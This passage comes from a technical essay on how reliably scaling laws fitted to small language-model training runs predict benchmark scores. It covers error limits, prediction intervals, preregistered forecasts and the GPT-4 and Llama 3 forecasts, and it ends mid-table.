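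Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, a filtered collection of English web pages, to check whether their results depended on the data. They kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter and used 44 compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. On eight benchmarks, models scored more than 10 points above chance, and the power law fitted about as well as it had with the original mixture. On mathematics and programming, the models performed no better than chance.

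Even the largest C4 run, at 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, was too small to reach the signal floor on GSM8K or HumanEval. C4 therefore raised the floor by a factor of more than 20 on GSM8K and more than 180 on HumanEval, possibly much more, compared with the original mixture, a quarter of which was code and mathematical reasoning.

For the eight tasks that improved, the experiment supports the shape of the curve but provides little evidence about the threshold, because the Apple team reported how well the law fitted the C4 runs and did not hold any out to test a forecast.

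Forecasts of loss sometimes fail on material that is rare in the training data, but not always. Gadre and colleagues found that forecasts of loss on computer code were often poor for models trained on C4, which contains little code. But forecasts of loss on German text were fairly accurate, with errors of at most 7.6%, even though the dataset had been filtered for English.

Two-stage laws also depend on the text used to measure the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* compares models trained on C4 and RedPajama, measuring loss on either C4 or code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two groups follow the same curve when the loss is measured on C4, but the C4 models appear better at any given loss when it is measured on code. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, changing the validation text reverses which training data looks better.

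This is probably because models trained on C4 have seen little code. Their loss on code is high relative to their general ability, so their benchmark scores are better than that loss would suggest. A direct law avoids this problem because it doesn't use a loss, but it still needs a separate fit for each training mixture.

### Tokens per parameter

Gadre and colleagues describe how the ratio of training tokens to parameters affects loss:

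L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η))·C^(−η)

M is the number of training tokens per parameter, and a, b and η are fitted constants. Because η is the same for every M, changing M shifts the curve without changing how fast the avoidable loss falls with compute. With the constants fitted to RedPajama (a = 212, b = 367, η = 0.136), a model trained on 640 tokens per parameter needs 3.3 times as much compute to reach the same loss as one trained on 20.

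This regularity makes it possible to forecast across token-to-parameter ratios. Gadre and colleagues used small runs totaling 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. The prediction was within 0.7%, though the larger model used about 300 times as much compute as all the small runs combined. Results fell off the trend at 5 tokens per parameter. The team had tuned its training settings only for a ratio of 20 and suspected that better settings would help.

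The Apple law with separate terms for parameters and tokens predicts a similar effect on accuracy. Its fitted constants imply that a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter reaches 5% on GSM8K at 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, with 1.5 billion parameters. At 160 tokens per parameter, a model needs only 0.85 billion parameters to reach the same score, but 6.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. On HellaSwag, the same change in ratio raises the signal floor by a factor of 3.4. A threshold in FLOPs can therefore be wrong by a factor of about three if a developer applies it to models trained at another ratio.

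### Tuning the small models

Small models can also mislead because their training settings are poor. Lourie and colleagues argue that this, more than size itself, explains why earlier researchers found scaling laws for loss unreliable at small scale. In their experiments, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one such combination, a researcher would have to try about 37 for the smaller model and about nine for the larger.

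Searching at small scale takes little compute. If data grows in proportion to parameters, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Krajewski and colleagues tuned the learning rate on one model and used a standard method to transfer it to the others, instead of searching separately at each size. If their smallest models were further from their best settings than the largest ones, the small models would score too low and the fitted curve would be too steep. Better tuning might then lower the reliability threshold for accuracy, but nobody has shown this on the Apple benchmarks.

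Tuning doesn't remove the limit on how far a scaling law can be extrapolated. Lourie and colleagues fitted loss laws to separate samples of 128 runs, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it, and their estimates of the loss remaining at unlimited scale varied widely.

### Methods that help only large models

Some training methods help little or not at all in small runs but a lot in large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example using mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. He supposes that it gives the same benefit as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and by 4 at 10²⁵ FLOPs.

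If all the small runs use the method and its benefit grows steadily with compute, an ordinary fit will capture that growth. In Davidson's example, steady growth would make effective compute proportional to C^1.11, so the fitted exponent α would be 11% higher.

Forecasts go wrong when the small runs don't use a method that the large run does, or when the method's benefit appears only above their scale. Suppose a developer fits the Apple law to models without mixture of experts, with α at 0.3, and measures the 1.1-fold gain from mixture of experts at 10²⁰ FLOPs. The developer then applies the same gain to a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs and predicts a score of 50%. If the true gain at that scale is fourfold, the model would score 62%. The forecast would have a relative error of 20% even if the law fit the small runs perfectly.

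Davidson's figures illustrate the mechanism but aren't measurements. The Apple experiments don't test it either, because all their models share the same basic architecture and training recipe. Krajewski and colleagues warn that the exponents may depend on the recipe.

Lourie and colleagues studied where to place normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Placing them before each main block instead of after it helps most in deep models, and researchers took years to settle on this placement. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Over that range, placing the layers before each block worked better.

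Beyond that range, the forecast depended on whether both designs were assumed to have the same limit on how low the loss could go. The curves predicted that placing the layers first would stay ahead if the limit was shared, but that placing them after each block would eventually do better if each design could have its own. The small runs could therefore show which design was better at nearby sizes, but not at much larger ones.

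### Tasks that may have no threshold

The strongest evidence against a general threshold comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, which reanalyses the 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39%), performance follows the kind of smooth curve Gadre and colleagues used to convert loss into error. The other 28 fall into five groups, though the paper gives no numerical rule for assigning tasks to groups.

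| Pattern | As models improve, scores on the task | Would larger small runs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | stay low, then rise sharply | Probably, once they reach the rise |
| Trendless | show no clear change | Perhaps, if the models are below the signal floor |
| Noisy | improve, but with a lot of scatter | More questions or repeated runs may help more |
| Nonmonotonic | change direction | Only if they include the last change of direction |
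| Inverse | get worse | Only if the decline continues or they include its end |

The first two groups fit the idea of a threshold. In the reanalysis, 95 of the 104 models have at most 411 million parameters and used no more than 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. On a hard task, models this small may all score at chance. The breakthrough tasks follow an S-curve, which the reanalysis counts as irregular but the Apple law is designed to fit, so some of them might count as predictable in Apple's test.

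Short tests probably explain part of the noise. Fifteen of the 46 tasks have fewer than 300 questions, and two have only 32. Apple's benchmarks are mostly longer and better established, so its success on eleven of twelve doesn't contradict the 39%. The two analyses also tested different things. Apple tested whether a curve could predict the scores of a few larger models at a ratio of up to 6.7, while the reanalysis tested whether one type of curve describes the results across the whole range of models.

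A task can be unpredictable even when models score above chance on it. Two of the 17 tasks that passed Gadre and colleagues' filter behaved irregularly. Performance on a set of computer science problems jumped in a step, and CommonsenseQA scores changed direction as models improved.

The pattern can also depend on the test setup. The reanalysis compares the same tasks in a second project, using 200 checkpoints from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA improved smoothly in that project. The two projects differed in architecture, prompts and the number of answer options, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. MMLU scores rose in both projects, but with different shapes and amounts of noise. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in the second project because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend was visible over the wider range in the first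 project.

Errors in a test can also create irregular patterns. Gadre and colleagues used software whose version of Social IQa had incorrect answer labels, so a model that got better at the real task could have scored lower. The reanalysis leaves this task out of its comparison of setups.

When a task's scores truly change direction, adding larger runs can make a forecast worse. Suppose scores fall from 50% at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 45% at 10²¹ and 40% at 10²², then rise to 55% at 10²³. A straight line through the first two points correctly predicts 40% at 10²². A line through the first three predicts 35% at 10²³, which is 20 points too low. Raising the cutoff from just above 10²¹ FLOPs to just above 10²² therefore makes the forecast fail, even though both forecasts extrapolate to ten times the compute of the largest run used.

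Apple's logistic regression can't represent this, because its success curve can only rise or only fall as the cutoff increases. A developer would need runs beyond the turn, and would have to either drop the earlier runs or use a formula that allows for a turn. Even then, the small runs can't rule out another turn. A study can show at most that a task has no threshold within the range it tested.

Krajewski and colleagues suggest that thresholds and a fixed data mixture can reconcile the predictable and unpredictable results. That is plausible for tasks where small models are guessing or have only begun to improve, but it doesn't explain inverse scaling, or a task whose scores scale smoothly in one test format and irregularly in another. As a partial check, someone could take the published data, drop the scores near chance from the 46 tasks, refit an S-shaped law and count how many of the 28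 become predictable.

Lourie and colleagues (October 2026) still treat benchmark scores as hard to forecast, citing the 39% figure. They compare model designs by loss instead, assuming that models trained on the same data with equal loss have equal abilities. On tasks that show signal at small scale, such as ARC-Easy, both designs in the normalization study followed the same relation between loss and accuracy. But in the seed experiments described earlier, models with similar ordinary training loss sometimes differed sharply on a task, so the assumption can fail. It also doesn't apply when developers compare different training data, so Lourie and colleagues conclude that small experiments have limited power to predict the results of large ones.

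## How to report the probability of success

A probability of success applies only under the conditions in which it was measured. A 90% success rate could come from forecasting easy tests with runs almost as large as the target, or hard tests with runs a hundred times smaller. Krajewski and colleagues ask for the cutoff and the probability of success at that cutoff, but readers also need to know these conditions before they can use either number.

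### What to state

Li and colleagues propose a general checklist for scaling-law studies that covers the form of the law, the training setup, the data collection and the fitting method. Those details let someone else repeat the fit. A report that gives a probability of success also needs to define success and state how many tests were used to estimate the probability.

| Item | What to state | Does the Apple paper ask for it? |
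|---|---|---|
| Task and metric | Benchmark version, question format, scoring rule, attempts per problem | In part: it ties the threshold to both |
| Formula | The law and the fitting method | No |
| Data | The mixture and how the developer filtered it | Yes |
| Training recipe | Architecture, tokens per parameter, tuning method | In part: it warns that exponents may depend on the recipe |
| Signal filter | The lowest score that enters the fit, and what happens if too few runs reach it | No |
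| Cutoff | Its compute, and the number and range of runs below it | Yes, for the cutoff itself |
| Target compute | The compute of every model predicted | No |
| Error limit | Relative or absolute, and for each model or on average | No, though the paper uses one |
| Probability of success | Its value at several cutoffs | Yes |
| Independent tests | How many, how many failed, and what they have in common | No |
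| Interval | A range for the forecast and for the probability | In part: it suggests bootstrap intervals for forecasts |

The items marked "no" follow from the weaknesses described earlier. For example, without the target compute, readers can't separate how much compute the small runs used from how far they were from the target.

Krajewski and colleagues also suggest a "metric audit" for benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions. A researcher would group the questions by difficulty to see whether the total score is likely to follow a smooth trend. The result would go under task and metric.

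The number of independent tests is the hardest item to get right. Apple's main test covers twelve benchmarks and ten held-out models, for 120 predictions. But a model that turned out unusually well would probably score high on many benchmarks at once, so the 120 predictions contain much less information than 120 separate experiments would.

### How the error limit changes the result

The next table shows how many benchmarks each of Apple's direct laws succeeds on under different error limits, at the main cutoff of 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

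| Error limit | Power law, successes out of 12 | Broken law, successes out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% relative | 4 | 4 |
| 3% relative | 5 | 6 |
| 5% relative | 7 | 7 |
| 10% relative | 11 | 10 |
| 15% relative | 12 | 12 |
| 1 point absolute | 2 | 5 |
| 2 points absolute | 8 | 7 |
| 3 points absolute | 11 | 8 |
| 5 points absolute | 11 | 10 |

Lowering the limit on relative error from 10% to 5% cuts the power law's success rate from 92% to 58%. Which formula does better also depends on the limit. The power law is ahead at 10% because of one benchmark, TriviaQA, where the broken law's error is 10.13%. The broken law is ahead at 3% and at an absolute limit of one percentage point.

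Switching from relative to absolute error changes which tasks count as failures. With a 10% limit on relative error, the power law fails only on LBPP, where its average miss of 1.5 points is large relative to the models' low scores. GSM8K succeeds with a relative error of 9.7%, although its average miss of 5.6 points is the largest of the twelve tasks. With a 3-point limit on absolute error, LBPP succeeds and only GSM8K fails.

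Neither kind of limit is right for every purpose. A developer who wants to know whether a model will reach 60% on a mathematics test cares about the error in points. But if a programming model's value depends on how many problems it solves, a forecast of 10% for a model that solves 11.5% is a substantial miss, even though it is off by only 1.5 points. On multiple-choice tests, subtracting the points a model would get by guessing can also turn a success into a failure. For example, it would raise the broken law's error on Winogrande from 4.9% to about 15%.

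A developer can base the limit on forecast error on the decision they plan to make. Suppose they are choosing between two designs with predicted scores of 60% and 64%. If both forecasts are off by less than 2 points, the design with the higher forecast will also score higher, so a 2-point limit suits this decision. With a relative limit of 10%, or about 6 points, the developer could choose the worse design.

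Variation between training runs restricts how strict an error limit can be. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard deviation between runs that differ only in random seed reaches 2 points on most tasks for some datasets. With that much variation, even a perfect forecast of the average score would come within one point of a single new run only about 38% of the time.

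In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026) use scaled-down versions of Meta's recommendation models, which predict what users will click on or buy, to forecast how much a proposed change will help. They account for this variation by training an unchanged model repeatedly, measuring how much its results vary, and expressing forecast errors as multiples of that amount. An error of 0.7 means the forecast missed by less than the typical difference between repeated runs. The same unit would suit benchmark forecasts, though a developer would have to pay for the repeated runs.

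### Why 50% is a weak standard

Developers usually need several forecasts at once. If a plan depends on four independent forecasts, each with a 50% chance of success, as at Apple's 50% point, all four succeed only about 6% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, all four succeed about 66% of the time.

A modest number of tests is enough to estimate the 50% point, because successes and failures are both common near it. Failures are rare near the 90% point, so an estimate there depends heavily on a few of them or on the assumed shape of the curve. A report can include both points.

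Other fields do this or set a stricter standard. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with 50% and 80% probability, measured by how long a human expert needs. Engineers who inspect metal parts test a method on cracks of known size and plot the probability of detection against size. They commonly report the crack size at which they are 95% confident that the method will find at least 90% of cracks. The equivalent for scaling laws would be the cutoff at which a researcher is 95% confident that at least 90% of forecasts succeed.

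A researcher who sees no failures needs 29 tests to be 95% confident that the true probability of success is at least 0.9. If that probability is p, the probability of n successes in a row is pⁿ, and 0.9ⁿ first falls below 0.05 when n is 29. The same confidence takes 14 tests for a probability of at least 0.8 and five for at least 0.5. Any failure raises these numbers.

Apple's twelve benchmarks are too few to show whether a formula meets a 90% standard. If the benchmarks were independent, the power law's eleven successes would give a 95% confidence interval of 62% to almost 100% for its success rate, and the broken law's ten successes would give 52% to 98%. Either formula could therefore be the more reliable one.

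### Estimating an 80% or 90% point

The bootstrap described earlier can estimate these points without a logistic curve if it covers tasks as well as runs:

1. Draw a random sample of the training runs, allowing repeats, and use it for every benchmark. Sample separately within bands of compute so that each sample includes some large runs.
2. Draw a random sample of the benchmarks in the same way.
3. At each cutoff, fit the law to the sampled runs below it, predict the ones above it, and record the share of sampled benchmarks that succeed.
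4. Find the lowest cutoff from which this share stays at 80% or more, and do the same for 90%.
5. Repeat a few thousand times, then report the median of each point and the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

Some samples will not reach 80% at any cutoff tested. The researcher should record their thresholds as above the tested range, because leaving them out would make the estimated threshold too low.

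Resampling the benchmarks shows whether the result would probably hold for other tests of the same kind. A developer who cares about one benchmark should resample only the runs. The estimate is then the probability of success on that benchmark, given uncertainty about the runs.

The method works poorly with few benchmarks. If all twelve succeed, every bootstrap sample will too, so the bootstrap will give a success rate of 100% with no uncertainty. By contrast, a standard confidence interval for twelve successes in twelve independent trials starts at 74%. With eleven successes out of twelve, as for Apple's power law, resampling only the benchmarks brings the success rate below 90% in about a quarter of samples.

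Even a good bootstrap leaves out some uncertainty, and a report should say which sources are missing. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, resamples the held-out results 10,000 times and applies each sample to all four laws it compares, so no law benefits from an easier sample. It keeps the fitted curves fixed and states that its intervals therefore exclude uncertainty from the fit and from training seeds.

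### Prediction intervals instead of pass or fail

A success count doesn't show how large each error is, so Apple's individual errors are more informative. For the power law, the error is below 3.6% on half of the twelve benchmarks, below 7.3% on ten, and 13.4% on the worst.

A prediction interval is even more useful, because it applies to the model the developer plans to train. Suppose the forecast score is 60%, with an 80% interval from 55% to 65%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the forecast has about a 56% chance of being within 3 points of the actual score and about a 96% chance of being within 8. The interval therefore gives a probability of success for any error limit, whereas a single success rate can't be converted back into an interval.

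The spread of bootstrap forecasts is usually too narrow to serve as a prediction interval. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that this spread measures uncertainty about the fitted curve but leaves out the scatter of new models' results around it. Adding small runs reduces the uncertainty about the curve but not the scatter.

*Practical Scaling Laws* instead recommends conformal prediction, which builds an interval from the errors of earlier forecasts. The researcher sorts the runs by the quantity to be extrapolated, such as compute, and records the error of each prediction. With nine errors, an 80% interval is the forecast plus or minus the eighth-smallest absolute error. A 95% interval needs at least 19 errors, so Apple's ten held-out models are too few.

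Conformal intervals are valid only if the new forecast is as difficult as the earlier ones. An interval based on errors from sixfold extrapolations would be too narrow for a 100-fold extrapolation. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates with artificial data that the range of plausible loss forecasts widens as they extrapolate further, even if the formula is correct and the lowest possible loss is known.

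Different constants can also fit the same runs almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the standard five-constant loss law to each of four published sets of training runs, one of them from the Apple study. They used the usual search method, then looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the resulting curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

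Some of that spread arose because the usual method didn't find the best fit. Its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible value. But in an artificial example, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer an algorithm that finds the full range of forecasts from near-best fits. This range can't replace a prediction interval because it has no probability attached, but it can show that the runs barely constrain the forecast.

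Even with the two-constant power law, other slopes may fit nearly as well, and the problem is likely to be worse with the broken law, which has six constants.

### Checking the intervals

Intervals are calibrated if they contain the true value as often as their stated probability implies. Out of 100 separate 80% intervals, about 80 should contain the score the model later gets. A report should therefore give the share that do, called the coverage, along with the typical width of the intervals.

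*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports both the coverage and the width of its intervals for a related problem, estimating a model's missing benchmark scores from the available scores. Coverage of the 80% intervals stayed close to 80%, and their median width fell from 32.3 to 23.0 points as the researchers revealed more scores on each benchmark. A 23-point interval can be too wide for most decisions even if it is perfectly calibrated.

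*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives 95% intervals for scores on a public ranking of open models, and nearly all of them contain the observed score. That is encouraging, but an exact count of how many do would be better, because intervals that almost never miss may be wider than necessary. Most of the intervals were narrow, except those for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. The width came mainly from variation in the scores themselves, so better estimates of the constants would not narrow the intervals much.

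Wesanekar and colleagues use uncertainty to decide when to trust a forecast. Their system predicts how a small model's learning curve will continue, based on the curves of earlier models. If the uncertainty is too large relative to the prediction, the system rejects the forecast and the developer has to train the full model. They describe the uncertainty as calibrated but do not report coverage, so readers can't check the calibration.

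A report on a system that rejects some forecasts should give two success rates. Suppose a developer asks for 100 forecasts, the system rejects 40, and 57 of the remaining 60 succeed. The success rate is 95% for the 60 forecasts the system made, but only 57% for the 100 the developer asked for.

Checking coverage takes many forecasts. With 20 independent 80% intervals, the standard error of the measured coverage is about 9 points, so a researcher could easily mistake intervals with a true coverage of 70% for calibrated ones.

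### Measuring whether the decision was right

Developers often want to choose between options and don't need an exact score. To measure how well small models guide the choice of training data, Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether results from the smaller models correctly predicted which dataset produced the better large model. The share of correct predictions is the decision accuracy.

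Comparisons using models with 150 million parameters, which take about 2% of the largest models' compute, gave the correct choice in about 80% of pairs. Guessing would be right in 50% of pairs but would rarely come close when forecasting a score, so 80% decision accuracy is less impressive than an 80% success rate for score forecasts.

Magnusson and colleagues plot decision accuracy against compute, which is close to what the Apple team asks for. They average each experiment over three seeds, so their curve reflects variation from retraining the small models, while Apple's success curve uses one set of runs. But their target size is fixed, so more compute always means a shorter extrapolation too.

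The curves suggest that thresholds differ by task. On ARC-Easy, small models gave useful rankings with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. On HellaSwag, Social IQa and Winogrande, decision accuracy stayed flat up to some level of compute and then rose steadily. On BoolQ, only checkpoints from the target runs did better than guessing.

Some of these thresholds depended on the metric. On two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, small models solved too few problems to rank the datasets. Ranking the datasets by the probability the models assigned to correct answers raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%, even though ordinary accuracy still determined which dataset was better. Using this probability didn't help on two mathematics tests.

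Choosing well between datasets doesn't always require accurate score forecasts. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods that fit scaling laws to several model sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one small size. A ranking at one size can't show that one dataset will overtake another at larger scale, but such reversals were evidently not common enough to give the scaling laws an advantage.

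Small forecast errors don't guarantee good choices either. In one of the public tests by Wesanekar and colleagues, the average error was only about two thirds of the noise level, yet the predicted ranking of the proposed changes was unrelated to the true one. If the real differences between the changes are small, even small errors can put them in the wrong order.

Decision accuracy counts a wrong choice between two nearly equal datasets the same as a wrong choice between the best and the worst. The 300 pairs also come from only 25 datasets, so they amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests.

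A report of correct rankings should also include the close cases. On one of Meta's models, Wesanekar and colleagues ranked six changes perfectly, but these were the six whose true effect turned out to be larger than the noise. A developer would not know which changes those were before training the full models. Across all 14 changes, the rank correlation was at most 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match.

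### Fixing the choices in advance

A researcher who already knows the scores can choose the conditions that give the most favourable result. For example, Apple's power law has eleven successes to the broken law's eight with a limit of 3 points, but two to the broken law's five with a limit of 1 point. A researcher could accurately report whichever limit favours the law they prefer. They could choose the cutoff, signal filter, fitting method and benchmarks in the same way, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone.

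Developers can prevent most of this by publishing a dated record of the forecast, its interval, the error limit and the fitting code before anyone evaluates the large model. The Delphi team did this for the loss of its largest model, and the same approach would work for benchmark scores. If the developer later discovers a problem, such as wrong labels in a benchmark, it can correct the analysis and report the results with and without the correction.

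One successful registered forecast is weak evidence that a method is reliable, because it rules out only success rates below 5% at 95% confidence. Registration is much more informative when developers record many forecasts and publish the failures too.

Registration also comes too late for tests on models whose scores are already public. For these tests, the best protection is to report the success rate for a range of limits and cutoffs, along with the error on each benchmark. Anyone can do this for the Apple experiments using the released results.

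### A specimen report

The following report uses invented numbers. The developer has trained models with up to 10²² FLOPs and wants to know how reliably small runs can predict a model with ten times their compute.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks and metric | 24 tests of knowledge and reasoning, each with at least 1,000 questions; accuracy with one attempt |
| Formula | Two-constant power law, fitted by least squares |
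| Data and recipe | One fixed mixture of web text, code and mathematics; one architecture; 20 tokens per parameter |
| Signal filter | At least 5 points above chance; no forecast if fewer than five runs qualify, which counts as a failure |
| Runs in each fit | 12, spread over the tenfold range of compute below the cutoff |
| Targets | Three models with different seeds, each with ten times the cutoff's compute |
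| Error limit | All three models within 4 points of the forecast |
| Independence | All 24 tasks use the same training runs |
| Registration | Published before anyone evaluated the target models |

| Cutoff (FLOPs) | Target (FLOPs) | No forecast | Failed forecasts | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval if the tasks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | 10 | 5 | 9 | 38% | 19% to 59% |
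| 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 3 | 4 | 17 | 71% | 49% to 87% |
| 10²¹ | 10²² | 0 | 2 | 22 | 92% | 73% to 99% |

| Standard | Estimated cutoff (FLOPs) | 90% bootstrap interval over runs and tasks | Samples that never reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁹ to above 10²¹ | 9% |
| 90% success | 8.3 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ to above 10²¹ | 40% |

The extrapolation ratio is ten in every row, so a shorter extrapolation can't explain the rising success rate. Much of the rise comes from tasks that had too little signal for a forecast at the lower cutoffs. Among the forecasts the developer could make, the success rate rises from 64% to 81% to 92%.

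The estimated 90% point is much less certain than the table's single figure suggests. At the highest cutoff tested, the interval for the success rate extends down to 73%. In 40% of the bootstrap samples, the success rate never reaches the 90% standard.

If the developer uses runs of up to 10²² FLOPs to predict the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs, the cutoff is ten times higher than any in the test. Using the 92% figure for that forecast assumes that reliability doesn't fall as the cutoff rises. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs, the extrapolation ratio would be 100, and the report gives no probability for that ratio. The developer could estimate one by repeating the test at that ratio, but the existing models would allow cutoffs only up to 10²⁰ FLOPs.

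## Predictions for the largest models

The largest model in the Apple experiments used 3.77 × 10²² FLOPs. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. That is about 13,000 times as much, or 4.1 orders of magnitude. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which adds 0.7 orders of magnitude each year.

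### How far a threshold carries

A threshold measured on small runs is useful for predicting the largest models only if the amount of compute in those runs matters more than their distance from the target. Under the invented success curve used earlier to separate the two, runs as large as Apple's largest would have a 99% chance of successfully predicting the benchmark scores of a model the size of Grok 4 if only the amount of compute mattered, but less than a 0.1% chance if only distance mattered.

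Small slope errors also become serious over such a distance. With the slope error of 0.05 from the earlier example, the Apple law would predict 33% for a model that scores 50%. To stay within the 10% limit, the slope error would have to be below about 0.015.

Even a correct forecast may be of little use on the benchmarks that Apple used. The fitted curve for GSM8K, extended to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, gives a score of about 99%. Frontier developers want forecasts for much harder tests, on which models the size of Apple's may score at chance. Those tests have their own thresholds, which Apple's results don't show.

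Testing a law against frontier models is also difficult because many developers don't disclose their training compute. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* explains that the group estimated a language model's compute from its benchmark scores when the developer gave too little information. Using such an estimate to test a formula that predicts benchmark scores from compute would be circular.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3

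Two developers have published benchmark forecasts for models that were at or near the frontier at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI registered the forecast before training ended, using only information available before it began. The formula resembles Apple's direct law:

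−mean(ln p) = a/C^k

Here p is the share of successful attempts at a problem, and the mean is over problems. Apple's law uses the logarithm of the average score, while this one uses the average of the logarithms, which gives more weight to hard problems. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average score is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a score of 30%. An accurate forecast of this quantity therefore does not predict the usual HumanEval score, which was 67% for GPT-4.

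To avoid scores of zero, OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems (9% of the test), where small models' results are least informative, and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them.

The GPT-4 Technical Report shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group of problems. According to OpenAI, forecasts for the other groups did almost as well, except that GPT-4 performed worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The report gives no numerical errors, so readers can't check the forecasts against an error limit such as Apple's. It also omits GPT-4's training compute and plots every model's compute as a fraction of it, so readers can see the extrapolation ratio but can't work out a threshold in FLOPs.

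Some trends reversed at GPT-4's scale. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find tests on which larger models do worse, had fallen as models grew, but it rose with GPT-4. A curve fitted to the earlier models would have predicted a further decline.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a two-stage forecast of ARC-Challenge accuracy for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs of training compute. The Llama team used small runs of between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs to predict the large model's loss on correct answers, then converted that loss to accuracy with an S-curve. The forecast was only slightly too low.

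The report describes this as an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude, but the gap between the largest small run and the target is a factor of 3,800, or 3.6 orders. In the second stage, the Llama team fitted the S-curve to both the small runs and Meta's older Llama 2 models, the smallest of which used 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs, over eight times as much as the largest small run. A developer with no earlier generation of large models couldn't have made the same forecast.

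Bhagia and colleagues' model ladder had an error of about 17% on the same benchmark, even though its extrapolation ratios were much lower. The Llama 2 models probably account for part of the difference. Another likely reason is that frontier models were close to the top of the curve, where a given error in loss changes accuracy less; GPT-4 had already scored 96% on the test. One success on a nearly solved benchmark is weak evidence that the method would work on a harder one.

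### Forecasts published before the result

The best-documented advance forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are forecasts of loss from the open Marin project. Besides the Delphi forecast described earlier, the team registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are used for each token. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the run used 10²³ FLOPs and finished with a lower loss than forecast. Its compute was 2.7 times that of Apple's largest run, but 1/5,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

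*Meta Models* (2026) predicts the loss of a large Marin run from 77 checkpoints of four smaller runs and five early measurements from the large run, which had completed 3.84% of its training. The researchers fixed the forecast on 25 August 2026, a few hours before the next measurement. Over the next 14 measurements, the forecast's average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own scaling law. All 14 fell inside the forecast's 90% intervals.

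The run then crashed at about 15% of its training, so the forecast of the final loss remains untested. The 14 results are also successive points on one training curve, so they are weaker evidence of calibration than 14 separate runs would be. The 90% interval for the final loss was wide, from 1.85 to 2.46, and its upper end is higher than the loss of 2.25 that the model had already reached before the crash.

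There is less evidence about predictions of benchmark scores. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the team also forecast MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K scores for its Delphi models, but describes only the loss forecast as registered in advance. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before large training runs and hoped others in the field would do the same.

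### Laws fitted to many developers' models

Researchers who can't afford to train a series of models can use the many that developers have released. These models can't simply share one curve of score against compute, because some developers get much more ability from the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, deal with this by adding an intermediate step:

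S ≈ θ ln C + ν

ln(E/(1 − E)) ≈ β·S + δ

S consists of three numbers that summarise a model's scores on standard benchmarks, and E is its error rate on the task of interest. The constants θ and ν differ between model families, while β and δ depend only on the task. The method therefore assumes that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general ability, but that models with the same general ability get the same score on a given task.

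The first assumption fits the data well. Across 77 models from 21 families, the three numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, the first number rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

Ruan and colleagues tested the second step by fitting it to weaker models and predicting stronger ones. They divided the models differently for different tasks:

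| Task | Models in the fit | Models predicted |
|---|---|---|
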